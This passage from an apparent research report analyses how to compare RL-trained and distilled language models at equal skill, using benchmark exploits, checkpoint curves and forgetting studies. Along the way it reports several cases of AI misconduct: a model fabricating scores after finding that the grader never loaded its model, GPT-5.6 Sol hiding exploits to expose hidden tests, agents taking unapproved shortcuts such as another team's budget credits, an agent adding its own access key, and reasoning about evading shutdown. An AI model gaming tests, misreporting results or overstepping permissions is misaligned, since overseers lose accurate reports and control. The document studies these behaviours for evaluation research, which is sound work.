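Suppose two agents each pass 60 tasks out of 100. Agent A solves 58 as intended and passes 2 by an exploit, while Agent B solves 45 as intended and exploits the other 15. Matching on success rate treats them as equally skilled, but they solve 58% and 45% of tasks as intended.

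If $S$ is the success rate, $H$ the honest success rate and $X$ the share of tasks passed by an exploit, then $S = H + X$. When two students have the same $S$, the one with the higher $X$ has a lower $H$ by the same amount, so the student that exploits more is always less skilled at honest work. Using more tasks would reduce the sampling noise in the match but would not remove this bias.

The bias also affects the estimate of disposition. If both agents exploit only when they can't solve a task honestly, Agent A exploits in 2 of 42 such tasks (4.8%) and Agent B in 15 of 55 (27.3%). The measured gap in exploit rates across all tasks is 13 points. If Agent B were as good at honest work as Agent A, it would exploit in about 11.5% of all tasks, and the gap would be 9.5 points. Matching on success rate therefore makes the direct effect look more than a third larger than it is at Agent A's level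 of skill.

Thaman describes a real run of this kind. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model and report its scores. It read the program that checked submissions, found that it never loaded the trained model, and handed in made-up scores with an empty model file. The submission passed every automated check, and only recomputing the scores on hidden data exposed the fabrication. An evaluator relying on the visible checks would have counted the run as evidence of skill.

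OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same success rate on this benchmark, but only o3 used exploits. Thaman doesn't report how many of o3's exploits came in successful runs, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 76.1% to 87.9%. The two models' honest success rates could therefore be almost equal or more than 12 points apart.

### Three scores for one model

Evaluators who detect an exploit still have to decide how to score the run. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, showed how much this can matter when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model hid exploits in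 its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

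METR considers none of these a robust measurement. One problem is that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test set are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR had earlier put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or above, so GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that model or far above it depending on the scoring rule. Researchers matching GPT-5.6 Sol with an equally skilled model would choose very different models under the three rules.

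None of the rules measures honest skill directly. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure, which gives 58% and 45% for the invented agents above, assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. That assumption is sometimes wrong. When Thaman hardened the environment, for instance, o3 solved a task that it had previously passed by copying the answers.

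Discarding the cheating attempts gives 59.2% and 52.9%, but this assumes that the discarded tasks were about as hard as the rest. That assumption fails if a model cheats when it is stuck, because it will then cheat mainly on hard tasks. In METR's case, discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

All three rules also depend on finding the exploits. Thaman checked the automatic labels by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. With a sample of 50, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain missed exploits, which would nearly double the benchmark's overall exploit rate of 6.5%. If RL-trained students find subtler exploits than distilled ones, more of theirs will go undetected, and their measured honest success rate will be too high.

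### Success that comes from persistence

Even with perfect detection, matching on success rate can remove part of the effect researchers want to measure, an error called over-adjustment. Persistence, meaning how many times a model tries before it gives up, raises its success rate and is also part of what people mean when they call a model agentic. If RL makes a student more persistent, the student will complete more tasks, and matching on success will then adjust for some of the difference in persistence.

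If a model solves a task with probability $q$ on each try and makes up to $k$ independent tries, its success rate is $1 - (1 - q)^k$, as in pass@k. A model that tries once with $q = 0.5$ succeeds half the time, and so does a model that tries up to twice with $q = 0.293$, because $1 - 0.707^2 = 0.5$. Matching on success can therefore pair a skilled model that makes few tries with a less skilled one that makes more. If both models had $q = 0.5$, the one with two tries would succeed 75% of the time, and the two would not match.

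The effect on the agentic rate depends on the exploit. The table below uses two invented agentic tests, and all models have a disposition of 0.3. In one test, the exploit is plainly visible and the model considers it after each failed try. In the other, the task has no honest solution, and on each try the model finds the exploit with probability $q$.

| Agentic test | One try, $q = 0.5$ | Two tries, $q = 0.293$ | Two tries, $q = 0.5$ |
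|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit in plain view | 15% | 31.7% | 20.3% |
| Exploit hard to find | 15% | 16.8% | 27.8% |

The difference between the first and last columns is the effect of persistence at equal skill per try, which is about 5 points in the first test and 13 in the second. Researchers who match on success would compare the first two columns instead. In the first test they would find a gap of nearly 17 points, because the persistent model fails more often and has more chances to exploit. In the second they would find a gap of less than 2 points, because the persistent model's lower skill almost cancels the effect of its extra try.

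There is some evidence that unrequested steps often follow failed honest attempts. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on simulated workplace tasks in a terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Other language models reviewed the 86 runs counted as shortcut use and confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. The study doesn't measure persistence separately, but a model that stopped at the first setback would presumably have taken fewer of those shortcuts.

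Researchers can match on overall success without over-adjusting if they count persistence as a skill, but if they count it as a disposition, they need a measure of skill that persistence can't raise.

### Measuring skill on a twin task

One remedy for exploits is to build each task in two versions that differ only in whether the obstacle or shortcut is present. Researchers match the students on the version without it, where there is little to exploit, so the skill score contains few exploits. They then compare the students' agentic rates on the version with it.

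Mavali and colleagues have tasks of this form, since each of their altered tasks has an original in Terminal-Bench with the full instruction and no distractor. Researchers get different pairs of models depending on which version they match on. MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-5.4 mini both solved 35% of the altered tasks, but 51% and 45% of the originals. GPT-5.4 nano solved slightly more of the originals than DeepSeek V4 Flash (38% against 34%) but fewer of the altered tasks (25% against 32%). Some of this is noise, since there were only three runs per task, but the altered score also depends on how well an agent finds and uses the missing information, so it is a different measure of skill.

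Thaman's hardened environments are another kind of twin. They keep the tasks and remove most of the shortcuts, through four changes:

- The grader runs outside the agent's environment, accepts only strictly formatted output, and protects its own files.
- The agent can no longer read files that sit next to the task, such as cached answers.
- Each step includes a check that the agent actually did the work, for example by recomputing an intermediate result.
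- File names or codes vary from one run to the next, so the agent can't guess intermediate outputs.

| Environment | Exploit rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Protected grader only | 3.8% | not reported |
| Reduced file access only | 4.1% | not reported |
| Step checks only | 4.4% | not reported |
| Varied file names and codes only | 5.2% | not reported |
| All four | 0.8% | 82.8% |

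Together, the changes reduced exploits by 87.7% in relative terms. Task success fell by 0.4 points, well within chance. If the models had needed exploits to succeed, success should have fallen by several points. Either they could mostly do the work honestly, or many of the exploits had never earned a success, since Thaman recomputes the answers on hidden data. In both cases, the success rate in the hardened version is a better guide to honest skill than the rate in the original.

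This result may not hold for two particular students, because the published success rates are averages over 13 models. Even if R1-Zero, the most frequent exploiter, had failed every run in which it had exploited before hardening, the average would have fallen by only about one point. Researchers would need to run the hardened version on each student separately. Thaman also expects hardening to work less well as models find subtler exploits.

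Twin tasks double the number of runs and must be built carefully. Mavali's team had four people review each altered task by hand. Removing a shortcut can also make a task harder or easier in other ways, for instance if the file that holds the answers also helps an honest agent understand the data. A persistent student will still score better on the twin than an equally skilled one that gives up early.

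### Fixing the number of attempts

To remove persistence from the skill score, researchers can match on success per attempt, giving each student the same number of tries at a task. The usual time limits don't fix the number of attempts. Thaman gave agents 15 minutes per task, and Mavali and colleagues gave them 6 to 200 minutes, depending on the task. Within such a limit, a model can make one careful attempt or five quick ones, and a model that writes faster has time for more.

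The simplest version is to score only the first submission. This also prevents a model from using early submissions to learn about the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Calculating first-try success from overall success with the formula above would overstate it, because the formula assumes that tries are independent, but an agent can use error messages from its first try on its second.

A first-submission score doesn't measure how well a student recovers from mistakes, which is a large part of the skill that long jobs require. Students matched on this score may therefore differ in how well they debug their own work. An agent can also try several approaches before it submits, so researchers would have to limit the number of commands or tokens as well. A tight limit would penalize the student that writes longer reasoning.

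A reasonable compromise is to run the comparison twice, matching once on first submissions and once on honest success with the full budget. If the gap in agentic rate is much larger under one match than the other, persistence probably accounts for much of the difference. If the two gaps are similar, the choice of match matters less.

### Closing the honest route, or opening it to everyone

Researchers can also use tasks with no honest solution, as ImpossibleBench does, so that a more capable student can't avoid temptation by solving the task honestly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built this into a broader design of seven tasks, each run in eight variants, most of which change one thing at a time. In one task, an agent must stop a cloud service from being throttled when the team's budget runs short. It is allowed to scale down services and request an extension, but it can also take another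 team's credits without the finance department's approval.

A program checked the final state of the environment and recorded separately whether the agent completed the task, whether the official route succeeded, and whether the agent used the shortcut. With the official route open, the models completed 98.9% of tasks and succeeded by the official route on 95.7%. In the blocked variant, the models never succeeded by the official route, and completion fell to 12.0%. Shortcut use rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210.

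| Change to the task | Change in shortcut rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Stakes described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added to critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless for the task | −7.6 |

The last row is a control that compares two variants in which the agent may use the shortcut. Shortcut use almost disappears when the shortcut no longer helps, which suggests that the agents took shortcuts mainly to complete the task. Researchers can use the same comparison to check that a student's agentic rate reflects goal-directed behaviour and not indiscriminate exploring.

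Skill still matters when the honest route is blocked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that an agent in the blocked variant must be able to get round the block. Noticing that a task is impossible also takes skill, and a student that notices sooner has more time to stop or look for an exploit.

The result also depends on whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop. In a follow-up with two Gemini models on three blocked tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes, tested separately, each reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder of the policy, a clear rule in the prompt, and a tool for reporting the blocker, whose use counted as finishing the task. The samples are small and come from the models and tasks with the highest rates, but the drop is large. A test without an acceptable way to stop may measure how a model behaves when every permitted option counts as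 failure. Thaman similarly describes ImpossibleBench as a test of the capability to fabricate a pass and the Reward Hacking Benchmark as a test of the propensity to exploit when honest solutions exist.

The opposite approach is to use tasks that nearly every model can do honestly. In the open variants of the instrumental-choices study, differences in honest skill could make little difference, yet the two Gemini models took shortcuts much more often than the others. Across all variants, they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. But easy tasks give a model little reason to exploit, so exploit rates on agentic tasks may be too low to compare in a practical number of runs.

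*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) also uses tasks that can be completed without harmful actions. Seven models worked as system administrators, and language-model judges looked for power-seeking, such as an agent adding its own access key to the server while configuring it. The judges assessed the agent's approach regardless of whether it completed the task. After correcting for the judges' errors, the researchers estimated power-seeking rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model.

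Scoring behaviour separately from success does not stop skill from influencing behaviour. In the SysAdmin tests, a single conversation covers ten tasks, and the agent sees its test results as it works. One optional setting warns the agent that it will be terminated if its pass rate ends below 70%, and repeats the warning whenever the rate falls below that. A less skilled student would see more of these warnings than a more skilled one, so the two would face different tests. Researchers could avoid this by showing both students the same fixed series of results, though an agent that checks its own work might notice that the results are false.

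### Comparing only solved episodes

Comparing agentic rates only in the episodes each student solved does not replace matching, because the more skilled student solves harder tasks, so the two sets of episodes differ. The restriction ensures only that each student had enough skill for its own episodes.

In an invented test with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, both students take an unrequested step in 2% of easy episodes and 20% of hard ones, whether or not they solve the task, so each has an agentic rate of 11% over all 100 tasks. Both solve 45 easy tasks, but the stronger student solves 30 hard ones and the weaker solves 5.

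| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Agentic rate in solved episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 45 | 30 | 9.2% |
| Weaker student | 45 | 5 | 3.8% |

The stronger student now looks more than twice as agentic only because more of its solved tasks are hard. The filter is even worse if exploits count as solving the task, because it keeps successful exploits and drops failed ones.

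Mavali and colleagues' cue-utilization score has a mild form of this problem. It counts only tasks that the agent can solve in their original version, roughly 65 of the 89 for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Qwen-3.6-35B. GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher, but Qwen's tasks were probably easier, so the difference on the same tasks could be larger. The paper's distraction-resistance score isn't restricted to tasks the agent can solve.

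Comparing the students only on tasks that both solved holds the tasks constant, but a single success can be luck, especially for the weaker student on a hard task. It is safer to use separate runs of the hardened twin to select tasks that both students solve honestly most of the time, and then count every episode on those tasks, solved or not. However, the result covers only tasks within reach of the weaker student, which leaves out the hard ones where Thaman found the most exploits.

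## Comparing checkpoints along both training curves

Matching two students on a benchmark or on task success estimates the direct effect at only one level of skill. The effect may be close to zero at that level and large at others, and the result depends on which checkpoints the developers happened to keep. Researchers can learn more by testing both students repeatedly during training and comparing them wherever they were equally skilled.

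### How the method works

1. Train both students from one base model and save checkpoints of each, most closely spaced early on, when skill tends to change fastest.
2. Choose a measure of skill and an agentic test. The hardened version of a task, with its shortcuts removed, would suit the first purpose.
3. Run both tests at every checkpoint, with the same prompts, token limits and number of attempts.
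4. Plot each checkpoint as a point, with skill on the horizontal axis and the agentic rate on the vertical axis, and join each student's points into a curve.
5. Find the common range, meaning the levels of skill that both curves reach.
6. At several levels inside the common range, read the agentic rate off each curve and subtract one from the other.

The two students will rarely have checkpoints at exactly the same skill, so the fifth and sixth steps need interpolation. If one student has checkpoints with skills $s_a$ and $s_b$ and agentic rates $r_a$ and $r_b$, a straight line between them gives its rate at a skill $s$ in between:

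$$r(s) = r_a + \frac{s - s_a}{s_b - s_a}\,(r_b - r_a)$$

The gap at that skill is then

$$D(s) = r_{\text{RL}}(s) - r_{\text{distilled}}(s)$$

and it estimates the direct effect $\text{DE}(s)$. The compute behind each checkpoint does not enter the plot, so researchers don't have to decide how many RL steps are worth one pass through a set of traces. They also don't pick a pair of students because their scores agree, which limits the bias from regression to the mean. Unlike effective robustness, the method needs no large population of other models, because each student's curve serves as the baseline for the other.

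### An invented example

Suppose researchers save three checkpoints of each student, the last being the finished model. The RL-trained student's checkpoints have skills of 40, 50 and 60 and agentic rates of 6%, 10% and 18%. The distilled student's checkpoints have skills of 45, 55 and 70 and agentic rates of 8%, 9% and 14%.

The finished RL-trained student's rate of agentic behavior is 4 percentage points higher than the finished distilled student's, and its skill is 10 points lower. The two students' skill ranges overlap from 45 to 60. At a skill of 60, linear interpolation gives the distilled student a rate of $9 + \frac{5}{15} \times 5 = 10.7\%$, compared with 18% for the RL-trained student.

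| Skill | RL-trained | Distilled | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8.0% (interpolated) | 8.0% | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 10.0% | 8.5% (interpolated) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 55 | 14.0% (interpolated) | 9.0% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 18.0% | 10.7% (interpolated) | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The last column assumes 500 test episodes per checkpoint. The two students behave alike at a skill of 45 but differ clearly at 60, so matching them only at 45 would have shown no effect of the training method. Comparing the finished models would have understated the effect at the RL-trained student's skill of 60. The direct effect there is 7.3 points, but the total effect is only 4 because the distilled student's agentic rate is 3.3 points higher at its final skill of 70 than at 60. The 4-point gap could also be chance, since its 95% margin is about 4.5 points, while the margin for the 7.3-point gap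 is about 3.9.

These margins cover only the noise in the agentic rates, but skill scores are noisy too. Between skill scores of 50 and 60, the RL-trained student's agentic rate rises by 0.8 points for each point of skill. If the researchers measure skill on 500 tasks, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, the rate they read off this part of the curve could easily be wrong by another 1.8 points.

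The straight line is also an assumption. The distilled student's rate is 9% at 55 and 14% at 70, and there is no checkpoint in between. If most of the increase came just after 55, the true gap at 60 would be close to 4 points. If it came just before 70, the gap would be close to 9. Saving another checkpoint near 60 would reduce this uncertainty much more than running more episodes on the existing ones.

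### Forgetting at equal skill

The clearest uses of this design so far are studies of forgetting, or how much of its earlier ability a model loses while learning something new. These studies use accuracy on the new task in place of skill, and ability on older tasks in place of the agentic rate.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by each method, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For mathematics, the supervised models learned from correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so they were distilled students. The researchers plotted each version's accuracy on the new task against its performance on six older benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. They then identified the Pareto frontier, the set of versions that no other version beat on both axes, and fitted a curve to all versions within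 2 points of it.

At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their older ability, while the supervised models lost a good deal. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp loss of older ability. On science questions and tool use, the supervised models kept some of their older ability at low levels of new-task accuracy but lost it rapidly at high levels. In a comparison of two models with similar accuracy, the RL model's internal representations scored 0.94 for similarity to the starting model's, where 1 means identical, and the supervised model's scored 0.56.

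Trying more versions can improve a frontier by chance. The settings the paper lists allow 80 combinations for supervised training and 10 for RL. This should have favoured supervised training, so it doesn't explain why RL came out ahead.

A frontier is a less natural choice for a study of agency than for a study of forgetting, where everyone agrees that less is better and it makes sense to keep only the best checkpoints. Keeping only the least agentic checkpoint at each skill level would show how little agentic behaviour a careful developer could get from each method. A curve through every checkpoint would show what a typical run produces. These results could easily differ, so a study should state which one it reports.

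*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also reports similar results, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The supervised models learned from the correct answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The experiments were not designed to equalize the gains on the new task, but some of the gains are close. Each cell in the table below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks, in points. The other tasks include two sets of safety prompts. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm than GRPO.

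| Model and new task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |

In each row, at least one RL model matched the supervised model's gain to within 2.5 points and lost almost nothing. On a third task, instruction following, the supervised models gained 7 points more than the GRPO models, so comparing them at equal gain would require interpolation. A lower learning rate reduced the supervised models' forgetting, but even with more training they did not reach the same accuracy on the new task.

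Both studies also trained a student on output from an RL run. In Shenfeld and colleagues' study, the student matched its teacher, but it was only a small three-layer image-recognition network. Chen, Razin and colleagues used language models, and their student gained slightly less than the RL model and forgot slightly more. The two studies disagree about why the methods differ. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's forgetting closely follows how far its output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Chen, Razin and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52, and in some cases the supervised model had moved further but forgot less.

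*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's circuit for answering science questions survives further training. The circuit is the set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that account for most of the model's behaviour on the task. The study grouped the trained models by accuracy on the science questions, into bands of below 50%, 50% to 65%, and above 65%. Supervised training and RL preserved similar amounts of the circuit at low accuracy, but in the highest band the RL model kept 15.8 points more of it than the supervised model.

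This matches the invented example, with no gap at low skill and a growing one above it, but the evidence is thin. The study covers one model, and its bands are wide enough that two models in the same band can differ by many points in accuracy. The RL model also started from the supervised model, not the original one, so the comparison shows the effect of adding RL to supervised training rather than the difference between two separate routes from one starting point.

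These studies all measure forgetting rather than agency, and a model that keeps more of its old ability might be either more or less inclined to get round an obstacle. The studies do show that the design works with models of a practical size, and that a difference between training methods can depend heavily on the skill level at which researchers compare them.

### Instrumental reasoning along the OLMo-3 training run

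The study of OLMo-3-7B-Think by Alparslan and colleagues comes closest to a training curve for agency. It measured the instrumental rate, the share of responses that a judge model classifies as containing reasoning about things like evading shutdown. The rate peaked early in RL and ended below its level after supervised training, but the checkpoints in between show a somewhat different pattern.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Agreement with second judge | Agreement if second judge always answered "no" |
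|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| RL step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0 | 65.8% | 61.8% |
| RL step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7 | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9 | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| RL step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| RL step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1 | 64.5% | 64.5% |
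| RL step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6 | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| RL step 1,050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6 | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7 | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The rate had already risen to 38.2% during preference training, before RL began. It then stayed near 38% until step 450, except for one high value at step 200. With 76 prompts, each measurement has a standard error of about 5.6 points. If the true rate were 38% throughout, the highest of ten independent measurements would average about 46% or 47%. Reusing the same prompts makes the measurements somewhat less noisy, but the peak could still be largely chance. The fall after step 450 is too large and steady to be chance. Overall, preference training may have raised the rate, the first few hundred RL steps left it about the same, and the rest of RL lowered it.

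The last two columns suggest a problem with the second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. If Gemini had found no instrumental reasoning in any response, it would agree with the first judge, GPT-4o, only on the responses that GPT-4o also cleared. The published agreement is within 4 points of the share GPT-4o cleared in every row and identical to it in most. At the supervised and final checkpoints, the average difference between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score to three decimal places, as it would if Gemini had given every response a zero. Most likely, Gemini found almost no instrumental reasoning at any stage, or its scores failed to register. In either case, agreement was highest for the final model because GPT-4o flagged the fewest responses there, and Gemini's scores don't confirm the rise or the fall that GPT-4o measured.

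The significance tests compare the supervised checkpoint with the final model. The abstract gives p = 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a rank-based Wilcoxon test, but the results section gives 0.009 and 0.02, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. As a rough check, the published counts show that 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning between the two checkpoints and 3 started. A sign test on those 16 changes gives p = 0.011 for a fall, or 0.021 for a change in either direction. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore support a fall below the supervised level fairly well, whichever pair of p-values is correct. The increase during preference training is less certain, because 18 prompts started producing instrumental reasoning and 8 stopped, which gives p = 0.076 for a change in either direction.

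The study also tested the first and last of these stages in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, where the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. The smaller model's rate also fell overall, but two checkpoints are not enough to tell whether the larger model's rate rose in between, as the smaller model's did.

The researchers did not measure skill at any checkpoint, which is the main gap for a matched comparison. The developers of OLMo-3 saw gains on their own evaluations at each stage of training, so the final model is presumably more skilled than the supervised one. A loss of capability is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in the rate. But without a skill score for each checkpoint, nobody can plot the 16 points against skill or compare them with points from another student at equal skill. Running a standard benchmark on the same 16 checkpoints would fill this gap at modest expense.

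Alparslan and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which makes the rates harder to interpret because OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek's distillation samples averaged more than 5,000 tokens, although these prompts probably need less reasoning than mathematics problems do. When a response reaches the limit, the judge sees a plan the model was considering rather than its decision. The paper doesn't report how many responses the limit cut short. If OLMo's responses grew longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did, the limit would have cut off more of them at later checkpoints, and some of the decline could come from reasoning that stopped before it reached anything objectionable. Repeating a few checkpoints with a limit of at least 8,000 tokens would test this.

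### Two routes from one open base model

The OLMo-3 study follows one student along one route, but the same model family also includes RL-trained models, the other half of the comparison. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's release of the models, training data and code for every stage of development, along with intermediate checkpoints. The team made a Think model from a 7-billion-parameter base model by supervised training, preference training and then RL. They also made several RL-Zero models by running RL directly on the same base model.

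Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They report that the supervised stage of the Think model, Think-SFT, used about 2.3 million traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Think-SFT is therefore a distilled student, and the RL-Zero models are RL-trained students from the same base. Comparing Think-SFT with the final Think model, like comparing the Phi-4 pair, shows only what further training adds to imitation.

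| 7-billion-parameter model | Training after the base model | GSM8K accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 56% |
| Think-SFT | supervised, on teachers' traces | 92% |
| RL-Zero, six variants | RL only | 49–61% |

The finished models' GSM8K scores differ widely, and some RL-Zero variants score no higher than the base model. The gap nearly disappears when each model gets 16 attempts, because all of them solve 94–97% of the problems at least once. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models differ in reliability, not in underlying ability. Matching models on their 16-attempt scores would not help, though, because every model is near the maximum.

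The distilled student starts at 56% and ends at 92%, so it presumably passes through the RL-Zero range. Researchers could therefore look for a match among Think-SFT's early checkpoints. On GSM8K the common range would be only about 5 points wide, from the base model's 56% to the best RL-Zero variant's 61%, and the student would probably cross it after seeing a small part of its 2.3 million traces. A harder benchmark or more RL might widen the range, and two of the RL-Zero variants did train for more steps than the others. Because the data and code are public, a team could also extend the RL run or distil from fewer traces.

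The team would have to choose its benchmark carefully, because Karouzos and colleagues found that between 7% and 30% of the material in six of their 15 evaluation sets, including two sets of harder mathematics problems, overlapped with OLMo's post-training data. GSM8K was among the nine with negligible overlap. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately included some reasoning traces in the later part of the base model's pretraining. Both students share that history, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But it means RL-Zero had already had some imitation training, which could make the two students more alike.

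The finished models differ in how varied their answers are, which could directly affect an agentic test. On average, the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity of meaning across repeated answers, while the Think model kept 38%. Varied attempts help an agent get around obstacles, so researchers should record how varied each checkpoint's attempts are as well as its accuracy. The bigger practical limit is that the models have 7 billion parameters, and the RL-Zero variants trained on mathematics, code and instruction following, which did little to prepare them for long terminal tasks. The agentic test would therefore have to be simple, such as a coding task with a visible shortcut.

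*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve of the released 7-billion-parameter models for unsafe answers to harmful requests, without matching the models on skill. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model, 8.9% for Think-SFT and 7.6% for the final Think model. Preference training raised the rate and RL then lowered it, much as in the study of instrumental reasoning. The RL-Zero results varied with the kind of question used in training. According to the paper, the released models differ in both data and objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Matching the models on skill would still leave those differences.

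### Curves that barely overlap

Two students trained from one base model start at the same point, but their curves may share little beyond it. If distillation takes one student from 56% to 90% and RL takes the other only to 60%, the curves overlap only between 56% and 60%, where neither student has changed much. A small gap in that range is little evidence of what either method does when it works well.

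It is best to report the gap only within the range of skill that both curves cover. Extending the shorter curve with a straight line is risky because its slope can change. In the invented example, the RL-trained student's rate rises by 0.4 percentage points per point of skill up to 50, then by 0.8. Extending the first part of the curve to 60 would predict a rate of 14%, but the measured rate is 18%.

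Researchers can try to widen the range by training the weaker student for longer or giving it questions nearer its level. They can also distil from a weaker teacher, so that the distilled student's curve ends lower and has more checkpoints at the skill levels RL reaches. Each of these changes the training recipe, so the result applies to the new recipe rather than the original.

### One level of skill, two checkpoints

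Interpolation assumes that skill rises throughout training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that it does not always do so. In one of their tasks, the model combined four playing cards by arithmetic to reach 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in one of the tests, so the model had to apply the same skill under a changed rule.

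During supervised training, accuracy under the original rule kept improving, but accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then declined. The training loss did not reveal this decline. RL applied to the later checkpoints recovered much of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from the middle of the supervised run, and it generally did not beat the early peak. Comparing only the two finished models would have favoured RL, even though an earlier supervised checkpoint was better than both.

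The same pattern appeared on ordinary benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on an open set of reasoning traces. Its average score on six tests outside mathematics fell from 55.3 at its best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of supervised training, then rose to 54.6 after RL. Its mathematics averages at the same three points were 59.7, 62.5 and 62.9.

If researchers measure skill with a task like the changed-rule game, the supervised student's score rises and then falls, so it reaches some scores twice. Two checkpoints with the same score may behave differently, since the later one has had much more training on the teacher's text. Averaging them, or letting software join the points in order of skill, would mix them together. A second skill measure that keeps rising, such as accuracy on the original rule, can separate them. Researchers can then match models on both measures,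 or treat the rising and falling parts as separate curves and report a gap for each.

### Half-trained students and single runs

In the invented example, the finished RL-trained student has a skill of 60, and its match is a distilled student about a third of the way from one checkpoint to the next. That distilled student is an unfinished model that nobody would release. Its skill is still changing quickly, it may have picked up the style of the teacher's traces before their substance, and it probably hasn't reached the last part of training, when developers often reduce the size of the updates. A gap between the two students at that level could therefore partly reflect the difference between finished and unfinished models.

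One remedy is to replace checkpoints with shorter runs, each with its own full schedule, so that every point on the curve is a finished model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models this way. Another remedy is to keep training until the scores are equal. Chen, Razin and colleagues did this with a variant of supervised training in which the model writes new solutions at the start of each round and trains on the correct ones. They repeated the rounds until the model's accuracy on the new task matched that of ordinary supervised training, and the model forgot little or nothing. Complete runs take more compute than checkpoints, so a sensible compromise is to use checkpoints for the whole curve and confirm the most important levels with complete runs.

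Two complete runs of the same recipe with different random starting conditions can reach the same skill with different agentic rates, and testing more episodes doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points in agentic rate at a given skill. The gap between one run of each method then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points before any noise from the episodes, so the 7.3-point gap in the example no longer looks clear. With four runs of each method, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages falls to 2.1 points.

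Checkpoints from one run do not count as repeats, so researchers who calculate uncertainty by resampling should resample whole runs. The six RL-Zero models aren't repeats either, because the OLMo team trained them on different sets of questions or for different numbers of steps.

### Choosing checkpoints before seeing behaviour

Researchers can compare training curves at many points, and some comparisons will favour whatever they expected to find. In the OLMo-3 study, RL looks 21 points worse than supervised training at step 200 and 13 points better in the final model. Alparslan and colleagues avoided selective reporting by publishing every checkpoint, though their regression puts the break between the early and late trends at step 200, the step with the highest value.

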